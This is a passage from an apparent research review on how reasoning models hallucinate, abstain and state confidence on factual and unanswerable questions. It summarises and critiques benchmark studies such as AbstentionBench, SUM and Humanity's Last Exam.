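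They then tested two mechanisms on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. A model does more calculation for each token it writes, so a long chain could help even if its words are useless. The researchers replaced each chain with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain does not come just from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens but lowered accuracy from 4,096 on.

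Elsewhere, the paper reports expected accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets with ordinary thinking. If those figures are comparable, meaningless filler recovers about three-quarters or more of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The researchers put more weight on the gains that filler does not recover, which appear over many attempts.

The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered without thinking. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. To test the mechanism, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each chain of thought and remove any that gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini the remaining list with thinking switched off. It did considerably better with the list than with filler of similar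 length. On EntityQuestions, a list of facts worked as well as the full chain. However, the filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list, which might have helped.

Recalled facts can also be false. On SimpleQA Verified, chains whose checked facts were all true led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of that gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. In the same-question comparison described earlier, the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no effect. These slopes may slightly overstate the harm, because a question could qualify with only ten chains of each kind, and noise in the rates for chains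 without false facts flattens the fitted line.

Keeping only the reasoning chains whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

### Facts the model holds and facts it doesn't

If thinking works by recall, it should help only with facts the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question, without thinking. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two of them reversed.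 For example, if the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed one is which band played its first gig there.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from little-read pages and 11.3 on facts from popular pages, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

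The contrast is strong evidence for recall, though the second figure is less certain for the best models. If they have stored 95–98% of the facts, only about 40 to 110 remain to estimate how often thinking leads to a right answer about a fact they lack. Calderon and colleagues also leave out abstentions and grade each question only on responses that are clearly right or wrong, so their results show how often thinking finds a right answer but not how often it turns "I don't know" into a false one. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the harm came from this second effect.

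### Long answers with citations

All the questions so far have short answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more realistic test built from 950 starting questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge finds and reads the source. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For coding, the measure is the share of responses that contain an invented package or function.

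Without web search, thinking lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. GPT-5.2 with thinking had a rate 18 points lower than GPT-5 without it, but 13 of those points came from the newer model and five from thinking. In the DeepSeek pair mentioned earlier, the reasoner's rate was slightly higher than the chat model's, at 76.8% versus 75.8%. Web search made a bigger difference, lowering the rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

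Fan and colleagues also varied the effort setting on the legal questions. They judged up to five claims per response, or 1,500 in all. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the rate.

| Model and effort | Claims | Hallucination rate | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | about 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | about 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | about 493 |
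| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | about 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | about 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | about 651 |

About the same share of Opus's claims were unsupported at every effort setting, but it made more claims at high effort, so a reader would see about a fifth more unsupported ones. The cap of five claims per response probably hides some of the increase. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it thought, but its rate of unsupported claims fell enough that it made fewer of them overall.

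### When longer thinking helps

Longer thinking helps most when the model has stored a fact but can't recall it immediately. A modest amount is usually enough, and thinking beyond that can increase errors. When the model hasn't stored the fact, the effect depends on whether it still guesses. On SimpleQA, which asks about real people and events, gpt-oss-20b gave many more false answers at high effort. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, the same model hallucinated less often at medium effort than at low. The results may differ because real but obscure subjects leave traces in the training data that lead the model to guess, as Fan and colleagues suggest, while invented subjects leave none. However, gpt-oss-20b often exceeded the token limit on PhantomBench at medium and high effort, and unfinished responses may not be counted as false.

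A short answer also helps, since the model has only one claim to get right and extra thinking can't add more claims. This is the weakest of the three conditions, because GPT-5.2 also improved on long legal answers.

Letting a model abstain affects its error rate more than how long it thinks. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction to say "I don't know", Qwen3-8B's overall error rate on SimpleQA was above 90% with thinking on, compared with 30% with the instruction. Without the instruction, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates above 70%. Longer thinking did not consistently lower any of these rates.

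## Do reasoning models stop saying "I don't know"?

A model can have good reason to abstain either because it doesn't know the answer, such as the year in which John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, or because the question has no answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention her weight. Here the model has to notice that the question is missing information, rather than recognise a gap in its own knowledge.

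All the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have answers, so these benchmarks test only for gaps in knowledge. Reasoning models seem to abstain less on such questions. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unattempted and R1 left 81. Zeng and colleagues also found fewer "I don't know" answers. This supports the earlier guess that R1 beat V3 on SimpleQA but lost to it on TruthfulQA because R1 answers more readily. However, the two main studies of abstention in reasoning models mostly use questions that have no answer.

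### Outcome rewards and unanswerable mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on 40,007 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Two were pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They used an outcome reward and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second trained model to judge each response. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply received no reward.

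Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) is a dataset for testing models, made of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote so that they no longer had an answer. o3-mini could delete a condition, make one vague or impossible, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself.

In one of the original problems, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version omits that the integers start with 1, and four numbers then fit: 7, 21, 37 and 40. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers, although the problem doesn't give the number. It did the remaining algebra correctly and answered 37.

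Shi and colleagues measured how often each model refused to answer three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school-level word problems from UMWP, the 1,032 factual questions in SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 SUM problems that people had checked. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of the questions in each set, and no model refused more than 16% of any set.

The models rarely refused before training either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% after, so it was already answering 70% of them before training. The scoring was also strict, and only the exact reply "I don't know" in the required box counted as a refusal. A model that explained what was missing without using those words would have failed.

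### Rewarding "I don't know" on a tenth of the problems

In a second round of training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with SUM problems and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" only on those problems. The table shows the refusal rate on each unanswerable set after ordinary training and after training with the SUM problems.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
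| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The three larger models learned to refuse, and the best evidence that they learned to refuse selectively comes from the word problems. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP and still solved 88% of the answerable ones in GSM8K.

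The SelfAware result is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, even outside mathematics. But all the answerable questions they tested were in mathematics or physics, so a model could have scored a perfect 1.00 on SelfAware by replying "I don't know" to every factual question. To support their interpretation, they would need to show that the models still answer factual questions when they know the answers. The SelfAware questions also have no known answers, so they can't test whether a model recognises when it doesn't know an answer that exists. The new reward didn't teach this either, since a model that was unsure about a solvable problem still earned nothing by abstaining.

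Training with 10% SUM problems barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 30%, its average refusal rate rose to about 0.9 and its accuracy on solvable problems stayed around 0.49. With 50%, that accuracy fell to 0.43.

Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy at 10% "minimal". That is fair for MATH-500, a set of 500 varied problems on which none of the Qwen models lost accuracy, but harder to defend for AMC23, a set of 40 problems from American competitions. On AMC23, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.47 (about a seventh) for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.57 to 0.50 for its chat version, and from 0.57 to 0.47 for the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model had hardly learned to refuse, so excessive refusal is unlikely to explain its loss. With so few problems, the standard error of a difference is up to about four points, so some of these drops could be noise.

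GSM8K, with 1,320 problems, is a more reliable test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on it fell from 0.90 to 0.85, so the model failed on about 50% more problems. Shi and colleagues don't report whether the lost answers became refusals or errors. The difference matters because an error can mislead people, while a needless "I don't know" is only unhelpful.

Faulty training data may have contributed to the lower accuracy on solvable problems. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the problems that o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of them unanswerable, although they agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. If some of the remaining 13% still had an answer, rewarding "I don't know" taught the models to give up on problems they could have solved.

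### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a wider range of questions and models. They combined 20 datasets containing answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, and sorted them into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
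| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor of today? |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a television series? |

The first five scenarios test whether a model notices that a question has no definite answer. The stale questions have answers that may have changed since the model was trained, so they test whether the model recognises a gap in its own knowledge.

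The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when a question calls for it. Asking for clarification, correcting a false premise or expressing clear uncertainty all count, so a model doesn't have to say exactly "I don't know". A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The table compares models with and without reasoning training, averaged over the datasets. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, so its rows show the effect of the outcome-reward stage by itself.

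| Before → after (or without → with) reasoning training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → s1.1-32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B, outcome-reward stage | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, outcome-reward stage | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 75% → 80% | 69% → 66% |

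The study's headline 24% average drop in abstention comes from the first two rows and is measured in percentage points. Relative to their starting models, the two reasoning models abstained 30% and 39% less often. Both learned to reason by fine-tuning, without outcome-reward reinforcement learning of their own.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for verifiable answers make models handle uncertainty worse, but the outcome-reward stage lowered Tülu's recall by only one or two points. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is also small, and those models differ in more than reasoning training. Shi and colleagues found much larger drops after outcome-reward training, but they trained only on mathematics, while Tülu's stage also covered instruction following and came after two other stages of post-training. Some of Tülu's earlier training examples came from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's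 sources, which may have raised its recall. These results suggest that outcome rewards can reduce abstention, but the size of the effect seems to depend on what else the model learns.

Larger models were no better at abstaining. Llama 3.1's abstention recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When s1.1 had up to 4,096 tokens to think instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly, but its recall didn't improve on unanswerable problems made from GSM8K and got worse on UMWP. On science questions with the context removed, o1's recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

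Prompting did help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a long system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question) telling models not to guess and to ask about unclear or mistaken questions. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more from answerable questions. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but it is the easiest remedy for someone using a model today.

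### Newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared chat and reasoning versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. It used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which removes one necessary fact from school mathematics problems. Both sets mostly test whether a model notices a gap in the question. The prompt warned all models that information might be missing.

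The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the chat models as a group were better at abstaining. This result came from four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. But their statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if reasoning training only made the models better at answering. The two versions of a model may also differ in more than reasoning training. In a small experiment, 83 people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did.

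Two tests that use images gave mixed results, and reasoning models didn't always abstain less than older ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models received a picture and an instruction for a robot, and had to abstain when appropriate. GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full model. But in *VB* (2026), which asks what is visible in a picture, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 questions, compared with 16 for the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, another reasoning model, abstained on 14. Despite abstaining more, GPT-5 scored lower overall than both.

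### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can identify the problem with an unanswerable question and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues asked s1.1 how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. They gave it four possible answers but no ladder length or speed. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the length was missing, then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the options and chose 6√2 metres per second. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged it to pick something, but it also answered "How many bolts in total does it take?", a question with no context. It treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

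Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern more systematically. They used another model to mark sentences that mention missing information in each chain of thought, and the first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the chain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this. Something similar can happen when an answer exists. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), R1 often expressed uncertainty in its chain of thought but rarely abstained, even though the prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers.

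Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tried a reward that encourages a model to stop once it has noticed the gap:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the model responds correctly, which on an unanswerable question means abstaining, and 0 otherwise. The chain has $n$ sentences, and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains gets 0.625. If it abstains straight after sentence 10, it gets 1.

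They trained four small reasoning models this way, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention recall rose by roughly 15 to 18 points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the chains became 44% shorter. A simpler reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and correct abstentions, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The penalty for continuing to think therefore mainly reduced computation. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the models learned to abstain when training included unanswerable questions and rewarded abstaining.

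## Is a reasoning model's stated confidence more accurate than that of a model that answers directly?

Even when a model rarely abstains, a low stated confidence can alert users that an answer may be wrong. Reasoning models' stated confidence is generally more accurate than that of chat models, most clearly on reasoning tasks. On factual questions the advantage is smaller and sometimes reverses, and even recent models are badly overconfident on hard questions.

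### Comparisons between models of the same size

Yoon, Kim and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sources: two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

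Each model had to reason to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and then choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the chain of thought to start the assessment. Giving the chat models a separate turn for the assessment did not close the gap. The table shows three of the pairs on the factual questions, with the chat model first.

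| Pair | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.137 → 0.120 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
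| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.178 → 0.175 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The reasoning models were better calibrated on all three measures in every row, although they were less accurate in four of the six, so higher accuracy can't explain the gain. If neither model is underconfident at any confidence level, adding ECE to accuracy on NonambigQA gives an average confidence of about 89% for GLM-4 and 78% for GLM-Z1. GLM-Z1 was therefore about 11 points less confident on average, while its accuracy was only 7 points lower.

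Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but the true count is probably a little lower. The chat model had a higher AUROC in three cases and a lower ECE in a fourth, the comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.094 against 0.105). QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on also have identical scores, to three decimal places, on all six question sets, so one set of figures is almost certainly a copy of the other. Without the duplicates, the reasoning models did better on every measure in 26 of 30 comparisons, which is still a clear result.

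The reasoning models' advantage depends partly on how they are asked for their confidence. When models wrote a probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing a label, calibration generally got worse for both kinds of model, and on NonambigQA, the harder question set, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE mostly disappeared. GLM-Z1 had a worse ECE than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217), two other pairs were nearly level, and only EXAONE-Deep clearly beat its counterpart. The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, meaning their stated confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

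### What the chain of thought contributes

To find out which parts of the reasoning chain matter, the researchers edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in three ways and had the model state its confidence again. One edit cut the explicit assessment of confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the third, GPT-4.1 removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

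| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the assessment made little difference. Without hedges, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC rose, meaning its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA it now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its answers were generally right at 95% and generally wrong at 65%.

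Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning chain raised ECE about as much as removing the whole chain. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to this "slow thinking". However, the edited chain contained only support for the answer, and a one-sided case would make most readers more confident too. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends on the chain's content, but it is weaker evidence that exploring alternatives makes a model better at judging its answers.

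A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers showed three chat models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains, taken from other TriviaQA questions, and had them reason in the same way. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, while the other two models improved by only 0.02 to 0.05. GLM-4's starting figures come from the two-turn prompt. With the ordinary prompt, its ECE was already lower, at 0.084 and 0.246, so the examples helped less than the comparison suggests. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from how a model works through a question, regardless of its training.

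When the researchers cut the chains off at regular intervals, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on, but the chat models' did not. Forcing the reasoning models to continue past the end by appending "Wait," did not necessarily improve their calibration further. Studies that vary the reasoning budget test more directly whether additional reasoning helps.

### Calibration at each stage of training

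Yoon and colleagues did not separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated them using two lines of Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each line has a chat model, a model distilled from R1, and a third model that another developer trained from the distilled one with reinforcement learning. The third model is DeepCoder, trained on code, in the 14-billion line and Skywork-OR1, trained on mathematics, in the 32-billion line. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and asked every model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the ECE.

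| Test | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.427 | 0.160 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
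| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

On the four reasoning tests, ECE fell at each step, including for the 14B models. Higher accuracy could account for most of the first drop. On AIME, the chat model got 10% right and the distilled 32B model got 66%, so accuracy rose by 56 points while ECE fell by 51. The distilled model may have been as confident as the chat model. Reinforcement learning seems to have lowered average confidence on this test, by around 20 points, because Skywork-OR1 got only 51% right but still had a lower ECE than the distilled model.

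AUROC also rose, which doesn't happen automatically when accuracy improves. In the 32B line it went from 0.695 to 0.813 to 0.928 on AIME and from 0.556 to 0.777 to 0.876 on LiveBench, though it barely changed on SuperGPQA. So on most of these tests, the reasoning models' confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their mistakes.

Another way to avoid the accuracy problem is to use a test on which all the models are about equally accurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built one called LifeEval in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The model is told a person's sex and that they lived to at least a certain age. It guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the true probability from American life tables. Based on those tables, the best achievable score is 56.8%.

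Five reasoning models and six chat models had similar average scores, 54.2% and 52.8%, but the reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate. It averaged 53.5%, compared with 66.5% for the chat models. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Across questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat group includes some old and small models, but the closest pair shows a similar gap, with an ECE of 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1.

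LifeEval also suits reasoning models unusually well, since the confidence itself is something a model can calculate.

### Factual questions and "I don't know"

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, distillation made calibration worse and reinforcement learning brought it roughly back to the chat model's level in the 32B line. In the 14B line it recovered very little. Only R1 was clearly better calibrated than its chat counterpart. The reasoning models also nearly stopped abstaining. Zeng and colleagues counted the questions that each model left unanswered across the two tests:

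| Model line | Chat | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

The DeepSeek counts match those in the study by Tu and colleagues, so the two are probably the same finding. Models distilled from a chat model rather than a pretrained one also stopped regularly leaving questions unanswered. OpenThinker2-32B left only 43 unanswered.

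The prompt may have contributed, because it asked every model for its "best guess" along with a confidence, and a model that follows instructions closely would tend not to abstain. The loss isn't inevitable, since Wei and colleagues found that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and abstained more often.

Zeng and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions, while Yoon and colleagues found it better calibrated. The way they asked for confidence probably explains part of the disagreement. Zeng's models wrote a percentage, and when Yoon and colleagues tested numerical confidence, the distilled model had no advantage on NonambigQA. SimpleQA is also far harder than NonambigQA. The distilled model got 7% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 49% on NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely states a confidence below 55%, so it will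 look reasonably calibrated when half its answers are right and very badly calibrated when almost none are.

Even R1's advantage depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked the models for their confidence in a second turn, R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), chat and reasoning models differed only slightly on three sets of short questions, including TriviaQA, possibly because such questions need little reasoning.

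### Why a model can rank its answers well and still answer too many

AUROC and ECE don't show whether a model should have answered. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong most of the time, and some users ignore low-confidence warnings, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes.

In Zeng's results, R1 answered questions it should have declined. On questions that both V3 and R1 attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time, with an average confidence of about 66% (estimated as accuracy plus ECE). On questions that V3 had declined and R1 answered, R1 was right only 11.4% of the time, with an average confidence of about 49%. R1 was therefore less confident on the questions it was less likely to get right, as a good ranking requires, but it answered them anyway. The distilled 32B model did much worse. It was right on 3.7% of the questions that the chat model had declined, with an average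 confidence of about 75%.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, including in reasoning models. To the extent that this is true, having a model abstain whenever its stated confidence falls below some threshold would mostly reproduce decisions it already makes.

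### Frontier models on hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the test behind the best-known calibration figures for frontier models. It has 2,500 expert-written questions, and contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed on it. Each model states a confidence from 0 to 100% with its answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in expected calibration error (ECE).

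When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. Both figures have since improved, and part of the drop in calibration error comes from the rise in accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average confidence for four OpenAI models. For these models, accuracy plus calibration error is within 3 points of average confidence, so the same sum gives a rough estimate of average confidence for newer models. The newer models' names and scores come from a May 2026 table in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

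| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57% | 77% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | about 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | about 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | about 97% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more than five times as many questions correctly as o1, but its stated confidence seems to have been just as high. In November 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate model had almost the same accuracy as Gemini (46.5%) but a calibration error of only 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Two models can be about equally accurate on these questions and still differ greatly in how much they overstate their confidence.

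o3's low error doesn't mean that its confidence was informative. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number, and o3's error changed only from 34% to 36%. Its confidences were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100% with no clear relation to accuracy. On GSM8K, where o3 got nearly 97% of problems right, its average confidence was only 84%. Asking it to explain its confidence cut the calibration error there from 24% to 9%, although it never gave the explanation.

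The test exaggerates overconfidence to some extent because its questions are ones that earlier models got wrong. Some of its reference answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse investigated the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and suggested that around 30% of their reference answers could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. If a model confidently gives the right answer to a question whose reference answer is wrong, it is counted as overconfident.

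Other 2026 studies also found overconfidence, though none tested a starting model for comparison. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions as agents. They gave 72% of their 167 wrong answers with confidence above 80%, and only 9% with confidence below 50%. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model was overconfident when it predicted dates or yes-or-no outcomes.

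*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a frontier model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one, then tried. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems it solved above those it didn't more often than chance would (AUROC 0.714, where 0.5 is chance). It solved 3 of the 8 problems it put at 80–89%, and 2 of the 42 it put at 50–59%. None of its estimates was below 50%, either because the model avoids low numbers or because the study used only conjectures the model thought promising.

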